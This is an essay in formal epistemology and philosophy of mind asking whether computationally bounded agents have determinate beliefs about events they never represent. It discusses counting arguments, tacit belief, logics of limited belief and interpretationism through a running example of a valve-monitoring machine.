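# Can a computationally bounded agent have determinate beliefs about events it cannot represent explicitly?

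## What is the problem with beliefs in a finite mind?

Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy, describes belief with the mathematics of probability. In its standard form, a rational agent has a degree of belief in every event that could happen, and these degrees obey the laws of probability. People, animals and computers are bounded agents, with finite memory and limited time for computation, so they can store only a tiny fraction of these beliefs. Yet it is natural to credit them with many more beliefs than they store. Someone who has never wondered whether the mayor of Lyon owns 900 umbrellas seems to have doubted it all along. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit. The problem is to explain what, if anything, makes it true that an agent has a particular degree of belief in something it has never represented. This problem belongs to the philosophy of mind, formal epistemology and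 complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs.

### Events, credences and coherence

Consider a machine that monitors 100 valves, each of which either works or fails on a given day. An outcome is a complete list of which valves work and which fail that day, and an event is a set of outcomes. "Valve 7 fails" is the set of all outcomes in which valve 7 fails, whatever the other 99 do. "An even number of valves fail" is also an event. Philosophers more often write about propositions, but the difference is mostly in vocabulary. On the received view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a proposition is a set of possible worlds.

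A credence is a degree of belief in an event, expressed as a number. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent that is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. The encyclopedia's *Formal Epistemology* lists three: every credence lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth gets credence 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate credences. A machine with credence 0.02 that valve 7 fails and 0.9 that it works is incoherent, because exactly one of the two must happen and the credences should therefore add up to 1, not 0.92.

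The third law has a consequence that matters for everything below. Distinct outcomes exclude one another, so the credence in any event *E* is the sum of the credences in the outcomes it contains:

Cr(*E*) = sum of Cr(*w*) over all outcomes *w* in *E*.

The classical theories tie such a number to an actual agent through the agent's choices. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by their preferences among gambles. Bruno de Finetti, whose best-known statement of the theory is *La prévision* (1937), defined an agent's credence in an event as the price at which it would as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the agent's prices violate the laws of probability, an opponent can put together a set of bets on which the agent loses whatever happens. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started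 from preferences among acts, where an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. For example, an agent that would rather have a prize depend on valve 7 failing than on valve 8 failing counts the first failure as more probable. Savage proved that any preferences that satisfy certain postulates determine a probability for events and a utility for consequences, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, though Gaifman and Liu point out that the proofs need further and problematic assumptions. Savage's first postulate already requires the agent, given any two acts, to find one at least as good as the other. Ramsey and de Finetti need something similar, a preference or a price for every gamble the theory covers.

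Even if the only prize is one dollar, there is a separate bet for every event, which is a great many bets for a finite agent.

### Counting the beliefs

Each valve doubles the number of outcomes, so 100 valves have 2^100 of them, about 1.27 × 10^30. An event either contains or omits each outcome, so there are 2^(2^100) events, a number with nearly 4 × 10^29 digits. A memory of *B* bits has only 2^*B* possible states, so the machine would need at least 2^100 bits just to have a different state for each event, without storing a credence in any of them. A one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10^12 bits, so this would take about 160 million billion drives.

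Coherence reduces the number of credences an agent must store, but not to a manageable number. Credences in outcomes determine credences in all events, so 2^100 − 1 numbers are enough (the credence in the last outcome is 1 minus the sum of the others). Even at one bit per number, which is far too crude, they would fill the same pile of drives.

The machine cannot store just 100 numbers, one for each valve, and work out the rest from the laws of probability alone. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock 2007) gives the example of two propositions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. The laws imply only that the probability that both are true lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and that the probability that at least one is true lies between 0.7 and 1. To fix the probability of every combination of *n* simple propositions, an agent in general needs a separate probability for each of the 2^*n* ways of making them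 all true or false. With 300 propositions, which Pollock considers far too few for many real problems, that comes to about 10^90 probabilities, more than the estimated 10^80 to 10^85 elementary particles in the universe. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, a robot has opinions about only 50 independent propositions, and a full table of its credences has 1,125,899,906,842,624 rows.

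Pollock also gives an example meant to show that such cases are not exotic. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, half of them greasy, and each block has a button that sends a robot arm to remove it. The arm always succeeds with a dry block and succeeds one time in ten with a greasy one. Each removed block earns 100 dollars, each push costs two dollars, each look at the table costs one, and there are 300 chances to push. Most people Pollock asked soon found the plan he considers best, which is to push every button once and never look. But a full description of the problem needs the probability that each block stays put given each possible set of blocks on the table, and there are 2^300 such sets. Most of the AI planning programs that Pollock surveyed in 2006 could not encode the problem. He concludes that people cannot have the required probabilities already stored and must produce them one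 at a time, as they need them.

Pollock credits the underlying observation to Gilbert Harman, whose book *Change in View* (1986) reaches it by considering how agents learn. The usual Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization: on accepting some evidence *E*, the agent's new credence in *P* becomes its old credence in "*P* and *E*" divided by its old credence in *E*. So the agent must already have a credence in "*P* and *E*". Harman calculates that, to be ready to accept or reject any of ten pieces of evidence, an agent would have to record probabilities for "over a thousand such conjunctions" (2^10, or 1,024) for every proposition it might want to update. Staffel (2013) quotes the passage at length in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*. If the valve machine has ten sensors, each of which may or may not raise an alarm, it needs 1,024 numbers for "valve 7 fails" and 102,400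 for all the valves taken singly. A computer could easily store that many, but with 100 sensors the count for each valve is again about 10^30. Harman inferred that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing and that people do not reason by adjusting stored probabilities. In a review of the book, Feldman (1989) summarised the argument as being that the needed propositions could not all be represented in one's head.

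The counting shows that no bounded agent can hold an arbitrary set of coherent credences over the valves as separate items, but it does not show that every such set is equally hard to hold. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, objected that Harman had treated the worst case as the normal one. Most of a person's beliefs bear on most others only indirectly, if at all, so a system that records only the direct connections can be small. Pollock's blocks, for example, can be described in one paragraph.

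Staffel objects instead to the assumption that the credences must exist in advance. Suppose a spectator at a Formula 1 race is 80% confident that the driver in second place will finish second. Then the driver's team warns him over the radio that he must slow down or run out of fuel, and the spectator's confidence drops to 5%. On Harman's account, she must already have had a credence about his finishing second given a fuel shortage from that lap on, and similar credences for every other driver and mishap. Staffel finds this very implausible. The spectator knows roughly how races work and forms her new credence when she hears the news. This seems right as a defence of reasoning with degrees of belief, but it leaves open whether she had any credence about the fuel-shortage case just before the radio message. We can't settle that from how easily she produces one later.

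### How an event escapes representation

Events can go unrepresented for quite different reasons, and the counting argument runs some of them together.

Sometimes the only thing missing is an entry in the table. Suppose the machine stores a failure probability of 0.01 for each of 100 valves and treats the valves as independent, so that one failure makes no other more or less likely. It has no entry for "valves 3 and 41 both fail", but it can describe that event briefly and calculate its probability, 0.0001, with one multiplication. The machine could add entries for all 4,950 pairs. But there are about 17 trillion groups of ten valves, and at some point it has to leave some out, even though 70 bits are enough to name any one of them.

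The size of the event is no obstacle here. "An even number of valves fail" contains half of all the outcomes, some 6 × 10^29, and yet for independent valves with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀ its probability is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2*p*₁)(1 − 2*p*₂) … (1 − 2*p*₁₀₀)],

which takes about a hundred multiplications. With every *p* at 0.01 the answer is roughly 0.57.

Other events have no description that fits in memory. For example, someone could toss a coin for each of the 2^100 outcomes to decide whether it belongs to the event. The result is a legitimate event in probability theory, but in nearly every case the only way to specify it is to list all the tosses. There are fewer than 2^(*B*+1) strings of *B* bits or less, so in any fixed language, fewer than one event in 2^(10^30) has a description that fits in a terabyte of memory. Nobody can ask the machine about an event that has no such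 description, because the question would not fit in memory either.

The remaining obstacle is time. Suppose the valves sit in a mesh of pipes between a reservoir and a town, and consider the event that some unbroken chain of working valves connects the two. Describing this event takes one sentence and a plan of the pipes, which fits in about 1,400 bits if there are no more than 128 junctions. The failure probabilities, together with independence, determine the event's probability. But to compute it by brute force, the machine must go through every outcome, which takes some 40 trillion years at a billion outcomes a second. Better methods finish quickly on many layouts, but the general problem, called network reliability, is one that Millgram cites as hard in principle, meaning that a bigger and faster computer would not help.

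### Explicit, determinate and accessible belief

"The machine has a belief about this event" can mean at least three things. The belief may be explicit, meaning that the machine's memory contains a separate item for it. This is close to Harman's usage in the extract reprinted as *Change in view* (2008), where a person believes something explicitly if and only if a suitable representation is in memory. The belief may be determinate, meaning that there is a fact about what the machine's credence is, whether or not anyone can find it out. Or it may be accessible, meaning that the machine can produce it when asked, within its limits of time and memory.

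These come apart. The credence that valves 3 and 41 both fail is accessible but not explicit. For the reverse, imagine that the machine recorded a credence about valve 12 years ago, in an archive with a trillion unsorted records, and has one second to reply. The item is in memory and the machine cannot produce it. (Staffel, who follows the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, would not call this item explicit, since on that usage information is explicit only if a process can get at it quickly. The usage suits a theory of reasoning, but it builds access into the definition, and the two need to stay separate here.)

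Storing a credence does not guarantee that it is determinate. Suppose that two tables in the machine's memory give different probabilities that valve 12 will fail, 0.01 and 0.2, and that the repair scheduler uses the first while the alarm uses the second. Plausibly, no single number is then the machine's credence. Being able to produce an answer does not guarantee determinacy either. A machine might answer 0.10 for "at least one of valves 1 to 10 fails" and 0.15 for "not all of valves 1 to 10 work", which describe the same event. It is hard to see what fact about the machine's credence both answers could report.

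The controversial case is a belief that is determinate but neither explicit nor accessible. In the pipes example, the machine's stored probabilities certainly imply a particular number, but the machine has no entry for it and may have no way to reach it. If that number is the machine's credence, then the machine has a belief of this kind, but that condition is open to dispute. *Bounded Rationality* gives a human counterpart in which someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts you are already sure of, so by the rules of probability you should be confident of it. You would like the money, yet you stay silent. It sounds odd to insist that you believed the answer anyway, but it also sounds odd to deny that your beliefs settled it.

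The problem concerns an agent with *B* bits of memory and a fixed limit on the time it can spend on any computation, and an event for which it stores no credence. Is there a fact about what the agent's credence in that event is, and if so, what about the agent makes it a fact? If there is such a fact but the agent cannot compute the number, can the agent or anyone else find out what it is?

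## Does a finite mind believe only what it stores?

The most direct answer is that a finite mind does believe only what it stores. On this view, to believe something is to have it stored in memory in a form that guides action. Jerry Fodor defended the best-known theory of this kind, the language of thought hypothesis, on which people think in a mental language (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it. On Fodor's view, her mind contains a sentence of the mental language that means "there is orange juice in the refrigerator", and this sentence helps cause her to walk there.

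AI researchers have worked with a plainer version, which Hadley (1989), in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, calls the syntactic theory. An agent keeps sentences in a special region of memory, the belief base, and believes only those. Defining belief by a place for beliefs sounds circular, but Hadley suggests identifying the region by its use. A sentence belongs to it if the agent is willing to rely on the sentence as a premise when planning what to do. So a failure probability would count as a belief if the valve machine's repair scheduler consults it, but not if it is only in a log file that no program opens.

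Under this theory, an agent can believe one sentence without believing another that means the same thing. For example, an agent with "Mary has a brother" in its base need not believe that Mary has a male sibling. Hadley reports that many people find this hopeless, but some builders of planning programs did not mind, because they wanted a working program, not an analysis of belief.

### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

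Hardly anyone has ever had the thought that zebras do not wear overcoats, or that 385 + 23 is not 409. Yet most people would agree to both at once and say they had never thought otherwise. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even without these numerical beliefs, if a belief about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten values for each, there are a billion neighbouring beliefs. If Cynthia stored only one per cent of them, she would have ten million separate items stored about the contents of one fridge.

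Defenders of stored beliefs can allow the stored items to be something other than sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, point out that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. A mental map is an obvious candidate. One map of twenty cities fixes 190 facts about which of two cities lies further north. But it isn't clear whether someone with such a map stores one belief, twenty or 190, and a map of Europe doesn't account for beliefs about zebras and overcoats.

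The usual reply is that the agent stores a small core of beliefs and can derive the rest. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that people believe what they store and its obvious consequences. Harman's *Change in View* makes much the same proposal. If you explicitly believe that the earth has exactly one sun, you can easily infer that it does not have two, or three, so you believe those things implicitly. For example, Cynthia might store only "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". Given that Lucky Lager is a beer and that the door is part of the fridge, she can quickly derive that the fridge contains fewer than a hundred beers.

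Schwitzgebel, who rejects the whole picture of stored beliefs, objects that this reply gives up most of that picture. Its defenders ordinarily talk as if having a belief were having a representation with just that content, but if the reply is right, such cases are rare. There is also no known experiment that sorts Cynthia's beliefs into core and derived ones. She might take a few milliseconds longer to answer a question about beer than one about Lucky Lager, but so many other things affect reaction times that the difference would prove little.

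The valve machine has no stored entry for the event that valves 3 and 41 both fail. Suppose someone asks about that event, and the machine works out the answer, stores it for a week, and then deletes it to free space. It would be strange to say that the machine gained a belief and lost it a week later, since it would have given the same answer before, during and after that week. Storing an answer is different from deriving it, but that difference doesn't seem to determine whether the machine has a credence.

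### Having a belief and being disposed to form one

The bigger problem for the derivation account is that it counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can swiftly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4, so the account implies that they already believe it. Schwitzgebel, who gives this example, thinks that most people are only disposed to believe it until they consider the question.

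The distinction comes from Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while thinking about lunch. A question about France makes the person retrieve that belief, whereas a question about 112 makes the person form a new one, even if this takes only a second and is barely noticeable. The person is ready to answer correctly in both cases, so defining tacit belief as readiness to agree does not distinguish them. That definition also oddly implies that everyone who is awake tacitly believes "someone has just asked me a question", since anyone asked about it would agree.

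Audi's distinction works well for Paris and for 112, but it does not obviously help with zebras. Nobody retrieves the belief about overcoats from memory, so people seem to form it when asked. If so, the stored-sentence view was right about what people believe and wrong only about how they talk. Mark Crimmins offered a way to resist this conclusion in 1992. He proposed that an agent tacitly believes something if it is as if the agent believed it explicitly. Someone who saw a zebra in an overcoat on safari would be astonished at once, just as they would be if they had stored the sentence that zebras don't wear overcoats. But if a friend offers to divide 112 sweets equally among three children, someone who only knows the rule about digits may well nod, whereas someone who had stored the fact that 112 is not divisible by three would object.

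This seems to me the best of the replies because it explains why the two cases feel different. Its drawback is that "as if" comes in degrees, since deriving an answer is almost never exactly like looking it up, and that we judge whether it is as if a belief were there largely by how the agent would react.

Writers often use the word "dispositional" for both sides of Audi's distinction. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how one could work out an AI system's beliefs, goals and credences from its internal workings. Roughly, an attitude is occurrent if it is active now, and dispositional if it is inactive but can become active. In a neural network, the momentary activations would encode the occurrent attitudes, and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would encode the dispositional ones. This account fits the belief about Paris. But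 Chalmers adds that a system that believes *p* arguably also has a dispositional belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and the weights can hardly encode each of those.

Chalmers concludes that nobody could make a complete list of such a system's attitudes. One could only list the active or most significant ones, or search for those that meet some criterion. A list of active judgements would be finite, but it would omit the belief that Paris is the capital of France whenever the system was processing something else. A search would find that belief, but it would also find "Paris is the capital of France or zebras wear overcoats", and we couldn't tell from the result whether the system believed this before the search.

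A system can draw some simple consequences of what it stores and miss others. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it tended to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, though nobody had edited that advice. But when later researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Most people find that step as easy as any other. So how easily an agent can derive a belief depends on how the agent processes information, and the length of a proof is not enough to determine it.

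The definition of tacit belief matters for an objection that Schwitzgebel raises in passing. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, and the proof is short. If an agent tacitly believes whatever follows by a short proof from what it stores, then an agent that stores two contradictory beliefs believes everything. If it tacitly believes only what its own procedures would readily produce, it need not, just as people who hold conflicting beliefs do not infer arbitrary claims from them.

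### How easy is easy?

We are less inclined to say that someone believed something all along if they needed effort to work it out. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, observe that people who can say whether twelve is prime will usually maintain that they have known it for a long time, even if the question had never come up. People who can say whether 97 is prime will usually say that they worked it out. The longer they took, the less likely they are to claim that they already knew. Kaplan and Schubert therefore count an agent as believing a claim if it can see without conscious effort that the claim is true, given what it has learned.

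Nothing in this suggests a sharp limit on which events the machine can have credences about. If each valve in a plant independently has a 0.99 chance of working, the probability that the first *n* valves all work is 0.99 to the power *n*. Computing this takes one multiplication for *n* = 2 and one more for each further valve. If the machine has a credence for *n* valves, it is hard to see why one extra multiplication would leave it without a credence for *n* + 1.

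One can draw a line by setting a deadline. A machine that performs a billion multiplications a second and must reply within a millisecond can do about a million, so in a large enough plant there is a largest *n* that it can handle this way. But a faster processor could then double the number of events in which the machine has a credence, even though the machine would have learned nothing new about valves. That result is fine for accessible belief, which is supposed to depend on time limits, but odd for an account of which beliefs the machine has.

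The vagueness is less damaging than it may look. In a borderline case, it may be unclear whether the number counts as the machine's credence, but not what the number would be.

### Models with a limited reasoner

The standard logic of belief does not distinguish easy inferences from hard ones. It represents an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be for all the agent thinks, and the agent believes whatever is true in every one of them. If some sentences are true in all those worlds, so are their logical consequences. The agent therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige describes two chess programs that assume they have this property. Chess is a finite game, so the rules settle whether White can force a win. Because both programs know the rules, they conclude that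 they must know whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play.

Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) distinguishes explicit belief from implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what the agent holds true. It keeps possible-worlds logic for implicit belief and gives explicit belief a weaker logic that uses situations instead of possible worlds. A possible world makes each sentence either true or false, but a situation may support a sentence's truth, its falsity, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence when every situation in a certain set supports its truth.

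Suppose the valve machine explicitly believes "valve 3 or valve 4 has failed" and "valve 3 has not failed". Together these imply that valve 4 has failed. But a situation can support both the truth and the falsity of "valve 3 has failed" while leaving out valve 4. It then supports the first belief, because it supports one half of it, and it also supports the second. It does not support "valve 4 has failed". So the machine can explicitly believe both premises but not the conclusion. It can also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything.

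Logics of explicit belief can give an agent too few beliefs in one way and too many in others. Kaplan and Schubert point out that anyone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, and that many of these logics no longer imply this. In these logics, an agent who explicitly believes P also believes "P or Q" for every Q, however complicated.

In Konolige's deduction model, an agent has a base of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules can derive from the base. The rules need not be complete. An agent that stores "Fido is a terrier" and has a rule for reasoning from "terrier" to "dog" believes that Fido is a dog. If it lacks the rules that a search through all chess games would require, it has no view on whether White can force a win. But the agent believes everything its rules can eventually derive,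 even if the derivation applies the same rule a million times.

In Kaplan and Schubert's model, each agent reasons with a belief machine, which can be almost any procedure and may use diagrams or anything else internally. The machine has two functions. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence and returns the machine's next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence and returns yes or no in finite time. The agent believes exactly the sentences for which ASK returns yes. If the agent later works something out with pencil and paper and TELLs the machine the result, the agent's beliefs have changed. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes a similar treatment of knowledge, in which, roughly, an agent knows a sentence if its algorithm returns "Yes" when asked about it.

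Kaplan and Schubert asked when one agent can find out another's beliefs by simulation, which means feeding the other's known beliefs into a fresh copy of the belief machine and asking it questions. They proved that this method never wrongly attributes a belief if the machine satisfies three conditions. Any set of beliefs the machine can reach must be reachable by telling it a finite list of sentences, each of which it accepts without giving up an earlier one. The order of such a list must not matter. And telling the machine something it already believes must not change what it believes.

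The most natural way of making "easily derivable" precise is to limit the number of steps in a derivation, but that last condition, which they call closure, rules this out. Suppose a machine answers yes to whatever it can derive in at most one step. It has stored "valve 1 has failed", "if valve 1 has failed, the alarm is on" and "if the alarm is on, a mechanic is on the way". It believes that the alarm is on, which takes one step to derive, but not that a mechanic is on the way, which takes two. If it is then told that the alarm is on, it stores that sentence and can derive in one step that a mechanic is on the way. It has acquired a new belief by being told something it already believed. An observer who simulates the original machine by entering all its beliefs, including the one about the alarm, will wrongly conclude that it expected the mechanic. The same problem arises with any fixed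 limit on the number of steps.

### One example through three levels

Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque sort beliefs by the effort needed to reach them, rather than looking for a single limit. Level 0 contains what is stored and what obviously follows from it. Level *k* adds whatever the agent can conclude after *k* case splits. In a case split, the agent picks a sentence, supposes first that it is true and then that it is false, and checks whether the same conclusion follows both times.

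Schwering and Lakemeyer, in *Decidable Reasoning in a First-Order Logic of Limited Conditional Belief*, state the rules in a form that is easy to apply by hand. The agent stores clauses, which are sentences of the form "this or that or the other". For example, "If valve 1 has failed, the alarm is on" becomes "valve 1 works or the alarm is on". At every level, the agent can use two operations that don't count toward its limit on reasoning. In unit propagation, it removes an alternative from a clause when it has the negation of that alternative as a separate sentence. In subsumption, it accepts any clause formed by adding alternatives to one it already has.

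Suppose the valve machine has stored the following.

- Valve 1 has failed.
- If valve 1 has failed, the alarm is on.
- Valve 2 or valve 3 has failed.
- If valve 2 has failed, the pressure is low.
- If valve 3 has failed, the pressure is low.
- If valves 4 and 5 both work, the plant needs a mechanic (for an inspection).
- If only valve 4 works, the plant needs a mechanic.
- If only valve 5 works, the plant needs a mechanic.
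- If neither valve 4 nor valve 5 works, the plant needs a mechanic.

At level 0, the machine believes that the alarm is on, because it stores "valve 1 works or the alarm is on" and, separately, "valve 1 has failed", and unit propagation uses the second sentence to eliminate the first alternative. By subsumption, it also believes that the alarm is on or valve 77 has failed. It does not yet believe that the pressure is low, because every clause about pressure mentions valve 2 or valve 3, and the machine has no separate sentence about either valve that would let it eliminate an alternative.

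At level 1, the machine may make one supposition and its opposite. If valve 2 has failed, the pressure is low. If valve 2 works, then valve 3 must have failed, and the pressure is again low. The pressure is low in both cases, so "the pressure is low" is at level 1.

The machine cannot conclude from one split that the plant needs a mechanic. If it supposes that valve 4 works, the relevant clauses shrink to "if valve 5 works, the plant needs a mechanic" and "if valve 5 has failed, the plant needs a mechanic", and propagation stops because the machine has no sentence about valve 5 on its own. If it instead supposes that the plant does not need a mechanic, four clauses remain, each excluding one of the four combinations of states of valves 4 and 5. Together they rule out every combination, so the supposition leads to a contradiction, but propagation cannot begin because each clause still has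 two alternatives.

At level 2, the machine splits on valve 4 and, within each case, on valve 5, which gives four cases. In each of them, one of the last four stored sentences applies, and the plant needs a mechanic.

If the machine used as many nested splits as there are simple sentences, it would reach every logical consequence of what it stores, and so everything that Levesque called implicit belief, but it would run out of time. With 100 simple sentences, a program that tries every possible split needs up to 200 rounds of propagation for level 1, 40,000 for level 2 and about 10^23 for level 10. The machine can calculate the probability that water gets through the mesh of pipes to the town in a similar way, by supposing that valve 1 works, then that it fails, and weighting the two results by their probabilities, but doing this for all 100 valves is the brute-force computation again.

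Counting splits is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Reaching the end of a chain of a million conditionals takes no splits, so the conclusion is at level 0, even though no human reader would find it obvious. And if the machine stores both "valve 12 works" and "valve 12 has failed", propagation produces an empty clause, which subsumes every other clause, so the machine believes everything at level 0. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) describe a related logic in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that behaves the same way. They want an obvious conflict to have this effect because it allows reasoning by contradiction. They also note that a sentence's level depends on its phrasing, so two sentences that describe the same event can be at different levels.

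In Klassen and colleagues' logic, each level describes what an agent would believe if it spent a given amount of effort. Some other mechanism has to decide how much effort a situation deserves. If the scheduler allows the valve machine one split and the alarm program allows it two, there is an exact answer to whether the machine believes at level 1 that the plant needs a mechanic, and another for level 2, but no exact answer to whether it believes this when no level is specified.

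### Belief as the ability to answer

People can often answer a question phrased one way but not another, which is a problem for anyone who defines belief by what a person can derive or how much effort it takes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes an example from Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it is 40² − 3², but most cannot answer when asked for the prime factors of 1591. Yet the two answers have the same content. If beliefs are about contents rather than sentences, these people seem to both have and lack the same belief.

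Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge consists in having a method for answering questions of some kind in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, for example, means being able to answer indefinitely many questions. He remarks that without the requirement of truth, we would presumably be talking about belief. This approach resolves the puzzle about 1591, because a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

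A computationally bounded agent can escape omniscience even if its abilities combine freely. If it can quickly compute two functions, it can quickly compute the result of applying one after the other, but Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that continuing in this way does not let it compute everything. He listed a few simple functions and a few ways to combine them, which together generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

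The difficulty is that a single question belongs to many families. Is 432,150 composite (divisible by some number other than itself and 1)? People find this hard as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer only if they recognise the question as one of a kind they can handle. The event that an even number of valves fail also belongs to more than one family. One is the family of all events that a logical formula can describe, for which no known method is always fast. Another is the family of even-number events for independent valves, for which a hundred multiplications are enough. A machine that holds the formula for the second family but cannot tell that a question falls under it cannot use the formula, just as a person who hasn't noticed the final 0 cannot use it to see that 432,150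 is composite.

Knowing how effort grows with the size of a problem also doesn't settle any particular case. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which technically counts as polynomial because the number is fixed. Aaronson replies that such absurd constants are rare enough in practice, but he does not think complexity theory has come close to a satisfying account of what a person knows.

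Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, is more sceptical. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, some correct system of arithmetic has it as an axiom, and in that system the proof takes one line. So the time needed to compute the answer cannot be why we do not know whether the conjecture is true. Similarly, a program that only prints 0.57 answers the question about an even number of failures faster than any calculation could, but nobody would say it has beliefs about valves. A fast answer about a single event is no evidence of belief unless the agent can also handle related questions.

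Parikh looks instead at what agents do, including what they say yes or no to. He calls a state of belief incomplete if the agent agrees to some sentences but fails to agree to one that follows from them, and incoherent if the agent denies it. His example is the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates asks for the side of a square with twice the area of one whose side is 2. The boy says 4, then 3, and sees by simple multiplication that both are wrong. He finally agrees that the side must be the diagonal of the first square. Socrates concludes that the boy had the right notion in him all along. On Parikh's account, the boy's beliefs changed, even though he only assented to steps he found easy.

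## Can behaviour settle what an agent believes?

Interpretationists look at all of an agent's behaviour, not only its assent, and hold, roughly, that the agent believes whatever best makes sense of that behaviour. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker defended views of this kind, but they differed over what "best" means. Davidson held that an interpreter has to be charitable and take the agent to be mostly right and mostly consistent. For Lewis, the best interpretation assigns beliefs and desires that make the agent's actions reasonable and that someone with its history ought to have. Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

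Dennett's version, the intentional stance, comes closest to a procedure. You decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those desires. The success of such predictions confirms that the agent has the beliefs.

This approach doesn't require the agent to store its beliefs one by one. Suppose Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge, goes out to buy more before a party for a hundred guests. She acts as if she believes the fridge holds fewer than 100 beers, fewer than 101, and so on. An interpreter can credit her with all these beliefs without supposing that she stores each one separately. Similarly, if the valve machine always orders more spare parts for valve 3 than for valve 41, the best explanation may be that it considers valve 3 more likely to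 fail, even if it has never stored that comparison.

A thermometer also behaves as if it had beliefs about the temperature. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This condition plausibly excludes thermometers, but it doesn't limit how many beliefs a qualifying system has.

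### Too many beliefs

Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, accepts most of Dennett's outlook but argues that the intentional stance credits bounded agents with too much. Suppose a chess player has a winning series of moves but cannot look far enough ahead to find it in the time allowed. The rules and the position imply that the moves win, so a rational agent who wants to win ought to believe that they do, and the intentional stance predicts that he will play them. But he loses, and afterwards he may reasonably say that he could have found the moves with more time. By the same reasoning, any student who knows the rules of logic and wants to do well should get full marks in a logic exam.

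Dennett's answer was to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago asks how far to revise, and by what measure. One possible measure is Jaakko Hintikka's, which grades logical competence by how deeply sentences nest words like "every" and "some". "Every valve has a backup that some mechanic can reach" has a depth of three. An agent of competence three recognises every logical truth up to that depth but may get deeper ones wrong. This measure doesn't limit reasoning with sentences that contain no such words. For example, the valve machine needed two nested case splits to conclude that the plant needs a mechanic, but none of the sentences involved has any depth in Hintikka's sense, so by this measure the machine would believe the conclusion immediately. Competence also varies by subject. A mathematician who has worked on one theorem for months can follow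 far more complex arguments about it than about anything else.

An interpreter also cannot decide how much rationality to take away by counting the inferences that separate a belief from the agent's evidence. The same set of beliefs can arise from different inferences, and an interpreter who starts with the finished set cannot tell which ones the agent made. Suppose an agent believes that valve 1 has failed, that the alarm is on, and that if valve 1 has failed, the alarm is on. It may have inferred that the alarm is on from the other two beliefs, or it may have heard the alarm and inferred the conditional.

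Jago therefore proposes to start with a small set of beliefs and add to it. The interpreter begins with the sentences that the agent's actions and stated opinions show it accepts, along with the everyday truths that its senses make evident. These are the agent's minimal beliefs. The interpreter then chooses some inference rules and draws a tree, in which each step along a branch adds one conclusion, and looks for the smallest number of steps that yields beliefs which explain the agent's behaviour. Suppose a woman sees black clouds and accepts that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry. A step or two is enough to explain why she takes an umbrella, so the interpreter doesn't have to credit her with believing every truth of logic. If the number is *k*, the agent believes whatever it could reach in *k* steps. Jago calls this a fan model, because cutting every branch at the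 same length leaves a shape like a fan. To allow for uneven competence, the interpreter can also ignore branches that lead to irrelevant topics.

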